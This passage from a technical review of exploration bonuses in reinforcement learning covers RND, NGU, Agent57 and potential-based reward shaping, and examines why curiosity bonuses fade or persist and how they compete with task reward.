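RND avoids this problem because its predictor receives the screen that actually appeared, and the correct output for that screen never changes. Its average score in Montezuma's Revenge was 8,152, about twenty times that of the agent that predicted the next screen. Noise can still keep RND's bonus from fading by producing new images. The predictor can learn the images from a television with thirty fixed pictures, but a television that shows fresh static at every step keeps producing images the predictor has never trained on.

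Oh and colleagues found that RND learned a small MiniGrid task, in which the agent must find a key and open a door, but failed after they added a noisy television. They were promoting a rival method, so the comparison needs some caution. *Curiosity in Hindsight* reports that RND coped with some kinds of noise in a maze but performed much worse when the noise was extremely diffuse.

Noise keeps prediction errors from fading only if it is large enough. Parisi and colleagues put a ball in their grid that changed colour at random whenever the agent chose the "drop" action. The errors of the curiosity, RND and RIDE networks still decayed quickly, perhaps because one ball is a small part of what the agent sees. The noise did affect the agent with a count bonus and resets, whose use of "drop" rose from 5.6 to 22.2 per cent. But its success in other environments nearly doubled, because it also spent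 less time opening and closing doors.

### Predictors that are too weak or see too little

A regular event can still look random to a network that is too small or lacks the relevant information. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* warns that a poor learning algorithm, a limited class of models or a partial view of the world can cause the same problem as a noisy television.

In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the screen shows the keys the player holds but not which doors the player has already opened elsewhere. A predictor that receives only the current screen can't predict whether a door in the next room will be open, so its error there can persist even though the game's rules about doors are fixed. A larger network wouldn't help unless it also had some memory of earlier screens.

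RND is designed to largely avoid the capacity problem. Its target is a network that the predictor can represent, so a perfect predictor exists, though training may not find it. Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness, an unsuitable model, and a training process that fails to find the best model available. They claim that RND removes only randomness and the unsuitable model. They also tried a bonus based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction also involves no randomness, but the autoencoder may be unable to reconstruct every image well. An agent with this bonus did better than one without a bonus but worse than one with RND.

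This cause of persistence should matter less as systems become more capable, because a stronger predictor with a better memory can learn patterns that a weaker one would treat as noise. Greater capability won't reduce the prediction error from truly random events, such as the flips of a fair coin.

### Forgetting and rare events

A network can also get worse at something it once predicted well. In RND, the predictor trains only on the latest batch of experience. If the agent stays away from a room for a long time, training on other rooms can change the shared weights and raise the prediction error in the old one. The bonus there would then recover, and an agent could keep collecting bonuses by rotating among places it had already explored. A bonus based on exact visit counts can't recover this way. Burda and colleagues did not test for forgetting, and their digit experiment couldn't have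 revealed it, because the images came from a fixed mixture instead of arriving in sequence. The problem should be worse in very large worlds, where the gaps between visits are longer.

Rare events keep their bonus for a simpler reason. The predictor has few examples of them. A standard RND run used 128 copies of the game, each played for 128 steps per batch, over 30,000 batches, for a total of about 490 million steps. An event that happens once in a million steps would come up about 490 times.

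The predictor would train on even fewer of those examples, because Burda and colleagues slowed it down to give the policy time to learn from each bonus before it disappeared. With 128 copies of the game, the predictor trained on a random quarter of the experience, so it would see the rare event about 120 times. With 1,024 copies, it trained on about 3 per cent. The policy still learned from all the experience, so it got 32 times as much for the same amount of fading as in a run with 32 copies. The larger runs scored higher. The designer therefore partly controls how quickly an RND bonus fades, even when nobody sets a schedule for the bonus weight.

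### Rescaling the bonus

A bonus can also persist because the software scales it back up. Prediction errors vary widely between games and during training, which makes it hard to choose a single bonus weight. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, the discounted sum of future bonuses. If all the errors shrink by a factor of 100, the standard deviation eventually shrinks by about the same factor, and the bonus used to train the policy returns to roughly its original size.

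How much the rescaled bonus still fades depends on how much past experience the running estimate covers. An estimate that covers only recent experience cancels nearly all of the fading. If the estimate is instead the root mean square over the entire run, and the raw returns shrink as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, then the mean square is about (ln t)/t. Dividing the raw bonus by the square root of this gives a rescaled bonus proportional to 1/√(ln t). Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the raw bonus falls by a factor of 32 and the rescaled bonus by a factor of only about 1.4.

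A bonus that shrinks faster still declines noticeably after rescaling. If the raw returns fall as 1/t, the rescaled bonus falls roughly as 1/√t, a factor of 32 over the same stretch. So rescaling doesn't necessarily make a bonus permanent, but it can make a clear decline barely noticeable.

Parisi and colleagues multiplied the RND bonus by a fixed 0.1, so their curves reflect the shrinking error. Burda and colleagues say that the bonus disappears over time, which one would expect of the raw error but may be less true of the bonus their policy was trained on. To check whether a bonus has faded in a particular run, researchers need to log both the raw error and the bonus used in training.

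### Why did the agent dance with skulls?

The skull-dancing agent is the best-known case of a bonus that seemed to last. Burda and colleagues tentatively attributed this to how rarely the agent encountered dangerous states, but did not test the explanation.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" plots the bonus over the episode of Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent first picked up a torch, and matches many of the spikes to events on the screen. Eight were narrow escapes from enemies and four were lost lives. The agent had already been through such events several times. They still produced spikes, though much smaller ones than the torch did, so hazards had lost some but not all of their novelty.

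However, rarity doesn't easily explain why the dancing continued, because an agent that keeps jumping over a skull makes that scene common. If the dancing took up one step in ten, each batch would contain about 1,600 such steps, and the predictor would train on about 400 of them. After 1,000 batches, a thirtieth of a standard run, it would have trained on about 400,000 examples, and its error should have fallen substantially.

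Several other mechanisms could have kept the agent dancing with the skull. The skull moves and sticky actions disturb the agent's timing, so each jump looks slightly different, and the predictor may have been slow to learn all the combinations. Rescaling may have amplified a small remaining error enough to influence the policy. The agent may also have stayed near the skull because the bonuses elsewhere had faded further. With little task reward left to gain, even a tiny bonus could decide what it did.

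These explanations make different predictions. If rarity was the cause, the raw error near skulls should stay high only while the agent seldom goes there. If rescaling was the cause, the raw error should fall while the rescaled bonus does not, and holding the scale constant should end the dance. If the timing was the cause, turning off sticky actions should shorten the dance. Until someone runs such tests, the cause will remain uncertain, though the dance is good evidence that an RND agent can keep seeking out hazards late in training.

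### Paying only for what the agent can still learn

When randomness keeps a bonus from fading, the obvious fix is to reward only reducible uncertainty, which more data would remove. Learning-progress bonuses attempt this but take a lot of computation. A more practical method trains several networks to predict what happens next and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula. Each network predicts a probability distribution over next states, and the bonus is

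i = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy. Take two networks that both give a coin a 50 per cent chance of heads. Their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each separate prediction, so the bonus is zero. If one network is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails, the average is still 50 per cent and has an entropy of 1 bit, but the separate predictions have none. The bonus is then 1 bit, because one more observation would show which network is wrong. If the set of networks represents the agent's beliefs correctly, this quantity equals the information the agent expects to gain from its next observation.

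Caron and colleagues aim to prove that the information gain from a single observation tends to zero as data accumulates, and that the value of every policy under the combined reward tends to its value under the task reward alone. In one respect this claim is stronger than the entropy limit on total information gain, because it also covers continuous quantities that the agent can keep refining forever. The argument assumes that the agent updates its beliefs exactly, that its prior gives some weight to models arbitrarily close to the truth, that the data distinguish the true model from false ones, and that the noise has the same size everywhere.

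The argument is weak where it subtracts the entropy of the agent's final belief, concentrated on a single point, from itself to get zero. For a continuous quantity, that entropy is minus infinity, so the subtraction isn't defined. The conclusion still holds in simple cases, such as a coin of unknown bias, where the expected gain per toss shrinks towards zero.

The guaranteed rate of fading can be so slow that, in a complicated world, the bonus may not shrink much during a finite training run. For one standard type of model, Caron and colleagues give a rate of n^(−1/(2 + p/a)), where n is the number of observations, p is the number of dimensions in the state and action together, and a measures how smooth the world's dynamics are. With p = 2 and a = 2, a tenfold drop takes 1,000 times as much data. One of their test environments, a simulated four-legged robot, has 27 state variables and 8 joint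 controls, so p = 35. With the same smoothness, a tenfold drop would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as much data. The rate describes a worst case under passive sampling, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

They tested whether the bonuses fade in Mountain Car, a small control problem in which a car has to get out of a valley. In one version, random noise disturbed the car equally everywhere. In the other, the noise was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley, a case the proof doesn't cover. Disagreement fell towards zero in both versions, while prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off at higher values. The agent acted at random during these measurements, so the curves don't show what happens when a policy seeks the bonus.

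In a further test, Caron and colleagues used the bonus to train a policy and added planning, in which the agent practises on imagined sequences of events generated by its own networks. With disagreement as the bonus, the agent solved the version with uneven noise within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. With the entropy of the predictions as the bonus, it did so in 8 of 20. Without planning, the agent did not solve the task within 1,000 steps with either bonus.

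In practice the networks only approximate the beliefs that the proof assumes. Because they have similar designs and training, their predictions may match in a region where they have little data, and the bonus would then fade before the agent had learned anything there. Their predictions may also still differ after plenty of data, because training left each network with different errors. Caron and colleagues compared the networks with Gaussian processes, a method that represents uncertainty more faithfully, and found the networks only marginally worse, though they tested this on a simple chain of 50 states. Researchers use sets of networks because the computation needed for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations.

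The networks' predictions can also agree while being less accurate than they could be. Suppose every network receives only the current screen of Montezuma's Revenge, and the door in the next room is open half the time. With enough data, they will all predict a 50 per cent chance that it is open, and the bonus will fall to zero. A network with a memory of which doors the agent had opened could have predicted the door correctly.

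## Bonuses designed not to fade

Noise and rescaling can keep a bonus from fading by accident, but researchers also design bonuses not to fade. Parisi and colleagues reset their visit counts at random. A more common method is to measure novelty only within the current episode (one attempt at the task), so that everything counts as new again at the start of the next. The first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark had a bonus of this kind. The claim that bonuses shrink as the agent learns is therefore false for some of the most successful designs.

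### The case against fading

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, argue that once a place has lost its novelty, a fading bonus no longer encourages the agent to go back, whatever it might learn by passing through. Suppose a corridor leads to a locked door with an unexplored room behind it, and the agent finds the key only after the corridor's bonus has run out. The bonus no longer draws the agent down the corridor, so the agent has to rely on random actions. Designers can slow the fading to suit the policy's learning, as Burda and colleagues did, but this requires careful calibration.

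### An empty memory at the start of each episode

An agent computes an episodic bonus by comparing its current situation with a memory that it empties at the start of every episode. A place it visited thousands of times in earlier episodes therefore gives the same bonus as a place it has never seen.

Suppose an agent divides its time equally among the 100 states of a world, in episodes of 1,000 steps. It gets a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. If the counts restart with each episode, the agent collects about 0.5 per step in every episode. If the counts never restart, the bonus falls to about 0.01 per step by the thousandth episode. The episodic bonus is still capped, but its long-run average doesn't go to zero, even in a small, fixed world.

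Exact counts are no use in Atari games, so the agent in *Never Give Up*, usually called NGU, measures similarity instead. It stores learned features of each screen in the episode and finds the ten stored entries closest to the current one. Each of the ten gets a similarity score, from near 0 for something very different to 1 for a match. The bonus is

episodic bonus = 1 / (√(sum of the ten scores) + 0.001)

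If all ten entries match the current screen, the sum is 10 and the bonus is about 0.32, the lowest value this formula can give. The published algorithm sets the bonus to zero when the square root exceeds 8, but with ten scores of at most 1, the square root can't exceed 3.2. With these settings, an agent that stands still keeps earning about 0.32 per step, before the bonus weight, until the episode ends.

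The features come from an inverse model, like those of the intrinsic curiosity module, so they should leave out whatever the agent can't affect. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze where every piece of wall changed colour at random at every step. Each episode had a new maze, touching a wall ended the episode, and there was no task reward. Their agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack to the next one. An agent with an RND bonus learned to avoid the walls but did not explore, because the changing colours meant it could keep seeing something new by stepping back and forth between two squares.

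### A multiplier that fades only to one

NGU also has a measure of novelty over the agent's whole lifetime, and this one does fade. It comes from RND's prediction error:

α = 1 + (error − average error) / standard deviation of the errors

The agent multiplies the episodic bonus by α, a measure of lifetime novelty clipped to between 1 and 5. An error two standard deviations above average triples the bonus, and an average error leaves it unchanged. As the agent becomes familiar with its world, the multiplier settles towards 1 and the full episodic bonus remains.

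Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say that this bonus "does not vanish over time". They add that the exploration it produces is hard to turn off, because it is part of the value that the network learns for each action. They therefore train 32 policies in one network, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3. The network receives a label for the policy it should follow, so a designer can switch off exploration by selecting the policy whose weight is zero. All the main published scores come from that policy.

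NGU did well where rewards are rare. In Pitfall!, a jungle game with many rooms and hazards, it averaged 8,400 points, while no earlier agent had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features. NGU crossed 14 rooms before earning its first point.

The published scores also show how much the bonus still mattered after 35 billion frames of training. In Pong, the zero-bonus policy won by an average of 19.6 points, while the policy with the largest bonus weight lost by 9.7. In Boxing, they scored 99.7 and 3.8. Across the 57 games, the zero-bonus policy had the higher average in 45 and the largest-bonus policy in 11, with a tie in Seaquest. Many of the gaps are small, and each average comes from only three runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the bonus, because the zero-bonus policy had a discount factor of 0.997 and the largest-bonus policy had 0.99. Even so, the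 two policies would probably not play Pong so differently if the bonus had faded.

### When Agent57 stops exploring

NGU gathered equal amounts of experience with each policy, whether or not it was useful in the game. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) added a controller that chooses among the 32 policies. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, and on the last one, Skiing, after 78 billion.

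The controller treats the 32 policies as slot machines. At the start of each episode, it usually picks the policy with the highest sum of two terms: its average task score over a window of recent episodes, and an allowance proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the controller chose that policy within the window. The score excludes the exploration bonus that a policy earns, so the controller chooses a highly exploratory policy often only if its exploration leads to points.

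The allowance is also a count-based exploration bonus, and it doesn't fade either. The window covers 160 episodes during training, so N can never exceed 160. The controller also picks a policy at random half the time, which gives each policy at least one episode in 64 on average, so Agent57 never completely stops exploring while it trains. A second controller, which selects the policy for evaluation, uses a longer window and picks at random only 1 per cent of the time.

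Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues plotted which policy the evaluation controller selected over training in several games. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, it started with exploratory policies and later moved to ones with smaller bonus weights. This is good evidence for the sceptical case, because the controller moved away from exploratory policies once others scored better, even though the bonus was still available. In Hero, however, the controller generally selected a policy with a high bonus weight throughout training.

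These choices are hard to interpret because each bonus weight comes with its own discount factor. The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999, and the exploratory policies have lower ones, so they give less weight to distant rewards. The move away from exploration in Gravitar could partly be a move towards longer planning, and the preference in Hero could partly be for short-term rewards. Varying the two settings separately would show which one mattered.

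The controller also needs the policies' task scores to differ. If every policy scores zero, the averages are equal and give the controller no basis for selecting the policy without a bonus over the others.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) kept the NGU bonus, the family of policies and the controller in a successor to Agent57 called MEME, which beat the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames. Agent57 trained each policy only on the experience that policy had collected. MEME trains all the policies on all the experience, so the exploratory ones keep learning even when the controller rarely selects them. When such a system stops exploring, the exploratory policies are still in the network, and changing the label can bring them back.

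### Global and episodic novelty compared

An episodic bonus isn't always the better choice. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) tested when each kind of bonus helps. A contextual MDP is an environment that can change from one episode to the next, such as a game that generates a new map for each episode. They used MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. In one game, the agent must cross six rooms to reach a goal, and touching the lava walls ends the episode.

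Their global bonus was 1/√N, where N counts every visit to a map position during training. Their episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in each episode and 0 after that. They varied the number of maps and measured how much the value of each position carried over from one map to another.

| Number of maps | Similarity between maps | Reward with global bonus | Reward with episodic bonus |
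|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| unlimited | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A perfect score is close to 1, and an agent with no bonus scores about 0. The global bonus fails with many maps because it fades too early. An agent that has often visited the top-left corner gets little bonus for returning, even when the current map's goal is there.

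The reverse happened on a single map of corridors with many dead ends, where the global bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10. Suppose there are M corridors and the agent has time for only one per episode. Every corridor gives the same episodic bonus, so the agent may keep choosing the same one, and its chance of having picked the right one is 1/M. A global bonus works here because it fades in each corridor the agent has tried, so the agent moves on to the next.

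The two kinds of bonus also differed in more realistic settings. In Habitat, a simulator of photographed homes, agents saw more of each building with an episodic bonus than with either of two global bonuses. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the game is the same every time, RND did well and the episodic bonus did poorly.

Henaff and colleagues then multiplied the two count-based bonuses together. The product scored at least 0.83 on all four MiniHack tests they tried it on, including the corridors. Its formula resembles NGU's but lacks the lower limit of 1 on the global part, so the raw product fades as lifetime counts rise in a fixed set of positions. But in their MiniHack experiments they also divided the bonuses by a running standard deviation, which can cancel some of that fading.

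For a wider test on 16 MiniHack tasks, they replaced the counts with learned measures. The episodic part came from E3B, which computes

bonus = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ

where φ is a list of learned features and the matrix C summarises the features seen so far in the episode, plus a small constant on its diagonal. If each state has its own separate feature, this reduces to 1/(n + 0.1) after n earlier visits in the episode, with 0.1 as the constant. The first visit gives 10, the second about 0.9 and the third about 0.5.

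One of the global parts came from NovelD, which rewards a step from a familiar state into a less familiar one. It takes the RND error in the new state, subtracts a tenth of the error in the old state, and replaces any negative result with zero. NovelD normally gives this bonus only on the first visit to a state in an episode, but the combined method replaced that rule with E3B.

Multiplying the E3B bonus by either NovelD or RND clearly improved the median score over E3B alone, but adding either one to E3B gave no meaningful improvement. Henaff and colleagues suggest that this is because the global bonus shrinks during training while the episodic bonus resets each episode. The global bonus eventually becomes too small to matter in a sum, but in a product it still affects which of two states gives the larger bonus.

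They tracked the E3B–NovelD combination on four of the tasks. The global bonus started high and fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. The episodic bonus fell at first, probably because the learned features were stabilizing, and then rose as the policy learned to collect more of it. It fell again once the task reward began to rise, which they interpret as the agent shifting from exploration to the task.

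That second fall supports the sceptical case better than the decline of a global bonus would. The episodic bonus had not faded, so the agent seems to have given up reward it could still have collected. The agent also had only one policy, trained on the sum of the rewards. But the evidence comes from four tasks in which reaching the goal ends the episode, and the fall may partly reflect the agent taking a more direct route to the goal.

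### Can a task policy ignore the bonus?

A sceptic could argue that bonuses that never fade are harmless as long as the policy in use ignores them. NGU takes this approach, training one policy on task reward alone while the others gather experience and help train the shared network. The zero-bonus policy's result in Pong shows that this can work alongside policies with a large, permanent bonus.

The bonus can still interfere with a policy that gives it zero weight if that policy shares a network with policies that use the bonus. In Surround, a game in which two snakes try to trap each other, NGU's zero-bonus policy scored −9.6, while the same learning method without any bonus scored 9.8. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reproduced the problem in an empty room with one coin. Taking the coin earned 1 point and ended the episode, so an agent maximising the sum of task reward and bonus did best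 by avoiding the coin and exploring the rest of the room. As they increased the largest bonus weight, the shared network had trouble learning even the zero-bonus policy, which should have gone straight to the coin. Agent57 avoids most of this interference by using separate networks to estimate the values of the task reward and the bonus, and a version of NGU with that change reached a nearly optimal score in Surround.

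Selecting a policy by task score is a limited safeguard, because the highest-scoring policy may still be seeking novelty. In Montezuma's Revenge, NGU's full-bonus policy averaged 16,800 points and its zero-bonus policy averaged 10,400, so a designer who chose by score would deploy the full-bonus policy. Scoring above 16,000 required reaching the game's second level, and the zero-bonus policy had trouble learning which much earlier choices led there.

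The sceptic's reply doesn't apply when a single policy maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, as is usual, because no policy in such a system ignores the bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained a version of NGU with only one policy and a fixed bonus weight of 0.3, and it lost at Pong by an average of 9.4 points. The 32-policy version lost by 8.4 when they removed the task reward. In Pong, then, the single-policy agent played no better with both rewards than the 32-policy agent did without the task reward.

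A permanent bonus doesn't always harm a single policy this much. The one-policy version of NGU beat the same learning method without a bonus in Breakout and Q*bert, and the single policies in the MiniHack experiments often reached their goals. In those games, exploring and surviving also tend to raise the score. When a permanent bonus conflicts with the task reward, the outcome depends on their relative size, because a fixed bonus weight can change which policy is best.

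## Whether the task reward outweighs the bonus

A designer can keep the bonus weight small, which limits how much task reward the agent will sacrifice, or anneal the weight to zero on a schedule. A designer can also build the bonus so that it can't change which policy is best. This offers the strongest guarantee, but the methods for achieving it have a mixed record in hard games.

### When finishing the task ends the bonus

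Many tasks end when the agent succeeds, and its supply of bonuses ends with them. *Goal Hijacking* compares a policy that reaches the goal with one that never finishes and keeps collecting bonuses. Suppose the goal gives a single reward of R, and the agent could instead collect a steady bonus of b per step, with the bonus weight already included. As before, collecting it forever is worth b/(1 − γ) after discounting. An agent standing next to the goal therefore prefers the endless bonus when

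b/(1 − γ) > R

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, any bonus above 0.01 per step is enough to outweigh the task reward. At γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to 0.001 because the agent discounts future bonuses less.

Now put the goal T steps away, along a familiar path with no bonus. Discounting shrinks the reward to γ^T · R, so the agent prefers the endless bonus when

b > (1 − γ) · γ^T · R

The table gives the smallest distracting bonus for R = 1.

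| Discount factor γ | Next to the goal | 500 steps from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00007 |
| 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00073 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00061 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

When the task reward is far away, the agent is easiest to distract if γ is very low or very high. At 0.99 it hardly values a reward 500 steps away, and at 0.9999 it values the endless bonus highly. At this distance, the agent is hardest to distract when γ is about 0.998.

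If the bonus fades, the agent delays finishing the task but eventually finishes it. It gains by waiting another step as long as the next bonus exceeds (1 − γ)R, the value lost by getting the reward a step later. With R = 1 and a bonus of 0.1/√n on the nth step of waiting, the agent waits about 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.999. This is the earlier switching-point calculation, with the value lost to delay in place of lost task reward.

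### How small is small enough?

A small weight β does limit how much task reward the agent can lose. If the unweighted bonus always lies between 0 and c, no policy can collect more than βc/(1 − γ) in discounted bonuses. An agent that maximises the combined reward therefore gives up at most that much task reward. With c = 1 and β = 0.001, the most it can lose is 0.1 at γ = 0.99, but 1 at γ = 0.999. If the best policy for the task earns more task reward than every other policy by more than this limit, it also maximises the combined reward.

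The guarantee covers the policy that is best under the combined reward, but training may settle on a different one. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) give an example in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agents had to cross a grid along an invisible path that changed every episode. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to find the path by trial and error and remember it. Success earned a reward of 1, episodes lasted at most 128 steps, and γ was 0.995.

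In one version, the agent also received 0.1/128 each time it re-entered a familiar square. Even an endless supply of these rewards would be worth only about 0.16, so the reward for success should have easily outweighed them. But across five types of memory network, success rates fell from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent. The extra reward was for familiarity rather than novelty, but the same inequality applies to both.

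Malegaonkar and colleagues then added two of the episodic bonuses described earlier, E3B and NovelD. These are the average success rates over ten runs for RetNet, one of the five networks:

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| The same, minus 1/128 per step off the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| The same, plus 0.1/128 per familiar square | 7% | 55% | 53% |
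| The same, plus 0.1 per step of progress | 75% | 61% | 78% |

Both bonuses helped a lot when the task reward gave little or misleading guidance. When the task reward already guided the agent along the path, E3B reduced success in four of the five networks. NovelD did less harm and sometimes helped.

E3B helped even though its bonus was large, averaging about 0.021 per step. At that rate, the bonus over a full episode would be worth about 2 after discounting, twice the reward for success. A likely reason it still helped is that E3B gives little bonus for states similar to those the agent has already seen in the episode. An agent that reaches the goal after exploring would therefore have less bonus left to lose.

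When Malegaonkar and colleagues raised the bonus weight from 0.03 to 0.1, however, success after 5 million steps fell from about 22 per cent to zero in both networks they tested, with one run per network at the higher weight. In a separate set of runs, lowering the weight from 0.03 to 0.003 also reduced RetNet's success, from 47.5 to 30 per cent.

The version with a penalty for leaving the path suggests that even a small bonus can be enough. Without a bonus, the agents learned to stay on safe squares and never reached the goal in 20 million steps. Adding NovelD restored success, though its bonus averaged 0.0023 per step, less than a third of the penalty. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus doesn't have to exceed the penalty. The average doesn't establish this, because NovelD rewards only first visits within an episode, and its bonus could exceed the penalty on those steps.

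### One weight for many games

Two older studies of Atari games also found that a fixed weight helps in some tasks and distracts in others. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared pseudo-counts, the intrinsic curiosity module and RND, each added to the Rainbow learning algorithm, with ordinary ε-greedy exploration. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, then trained agents for 200 million frames on each game.

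The bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where ε-greedy did poorly and one version of pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points. In the other five games that researchers consider hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. On a set of five games, four of them easy to explore, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy in every game except Seaquest. RND and the curiosity module only matched ε-greedy on that set.

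Most of the harm that Ali Taïga and colleagues report in easy games came from pseudo-counts, though they describe bonuses in general as detrimental there. Their version of RND also left out techniques critical to its original score, and tuning on a single game may have produced bonus weights that worked poorly in the others.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. The estimated probability that a run with RND outscores a run with task reward alone on the same game was 0.49, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52. Neither method was clearly ahead overall, but RND did much better than task reward alone in Montezuma's Revenge and much worse in James Bond.

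Chen and colleagues also tried several bonus weights on a smaller set of games and found none that consistently improved RND. Lowering the weight isn't always safer. In James Bond, a high weight beat a low one, even though the game is easy to explore. A weight that made the bonus about equal to the task reward greatly improved RND in James Bond but made it worse in Yars' Revenge.

Their alternative, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the balance during training. It trains one policy on task reward alone and another on

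(1 + α) · task reward + bonus

The number α rises if the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and falls if it earns more. At α = 9, the bonus has a tenth of the influence it has at α = 0. The bonus therefore keeps its influence only while it helps the agent earn task reward.

In principle, EIPO requires the mixed policy to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows how much that is, so the algorithm compares the mixed policy with its current task-only policy instead. This protects against earning less task reward than the task-only policy, which may itself be poor.

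Against task reward alone, EIPO's probability of a higher score was 0.65, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.67. It also came out ahead of the other four baselines:

- standard RND
- RND with rescaled task rewards
- RND with a decaying bonus weight, where the probability was 0.59
- a method that kept two policies similar but didn't require equal task reward.

In most games α rose over time, so the agents moved from exploration towards the task, as sceptics would expect. In some games it fell, and Carnival's score jumped near the end of training as the bonus gained influence. EIPO's gains were less consistent when it used the curiosity module than when it used RND, so it may need retuning for other bonuses.

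### Bonuses that can't change the best policy

A stricter approach makes the bonus total the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) developed this idea in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* for reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack the right form. In one, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for moving towards a goal, so it rode in small circles to collect them indefinitely.

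The solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose state A has a potential of 0, state B has a potential of 10, and γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B gives an extra reward of 9. Moving back gives −10, which one step of discounting reduces to −9, so the round trip adds nothing. Over an endless run, all the later potentials cancel and the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Since every policy gets this total, the extra reward can't change which policy is best, however large the potentials are.

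*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the original reward except rescaling may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given this kind of shaping reward makes the same learning updates as one that receives no shaping reward but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. In the example, the second agent would start out expecting an extra 10 from B, then correct that estimate through experience.

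An ordinary novelty bonus doesn't fit this form. An agent that visits many new states collects a larger total bonus than one that visits few, so the total depends on the policy. The bonus for the same move also changes with the agent's history, whereas Φ depends only on the state. NovelD is close to this form because it rewards a rise in novelty from one state to the next. But its bonus is never negative, so a later fall in novelty doesn't cancel what the agent has earned.

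### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), a method for modifying novelty bonuses. The agent receives its bonuses as usual, then on the last step of the episode it receives a penalty that cancels them all, adjusted for discounting. Suppose it receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps and γ = 0.9. The bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 at the start of the episode. If the episode ends on the fourth step, the penalty is 2.71 / 0.9³ ≈ 3.72, which is also worth 2.71 at the start.

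Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended this to a family of methods called generalized reward matching (GRM). In one version, a penalty cancels each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes first.

Three conditions must hold for the best policy to stay the same:

- Every episode must end.
- The agent must pay back each bonus exactly once.
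- A bonus must not depend on what the agent does later.

Visit counts and RND meet the last condition. Most bonuses for "empowerment", which measure how much the agent can influence future states, do not.

A bonus with an offsetting penalty can still help during training, because the agent receives the bonus before it has learned to expect the penalty. An agent that already predicted the penalty perfectly would get no guidance from the bonus, so the method may be less useful for agents that learn to predict their rewards quickly.

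In tests on two small problems, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff edge, PBIM and GRM kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up learning. But Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that neither method beat plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge. They consider both methods effectively unsuitable for hard exploration tasks with long episodes.

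The size of the charge is one possible reason. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a charge of about 23,000 on the last step. A short delay between the bonus and the charge keeps the charge small, but the agent may then learn to expect the charge so quickly that the bonus gives little guidance.

The 2025 paper proposes a different method, ADOPS, which lets the total bonus vary between policies. It uses the agent's separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus, and changes the bonus only where the bonus would alter which actions are best. ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions. Forbes and colleagues report that it outperformed plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

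That is encouraging evidence that a bonus can persist without changing the best policy, though it comes from one game and from the method's developers. The ideal version of ADOPS also uses the true value of each action under the best policy. A real agent has to estimate these values, and can't do so accurately before it finds the task reward.

### A task in which no weight matters

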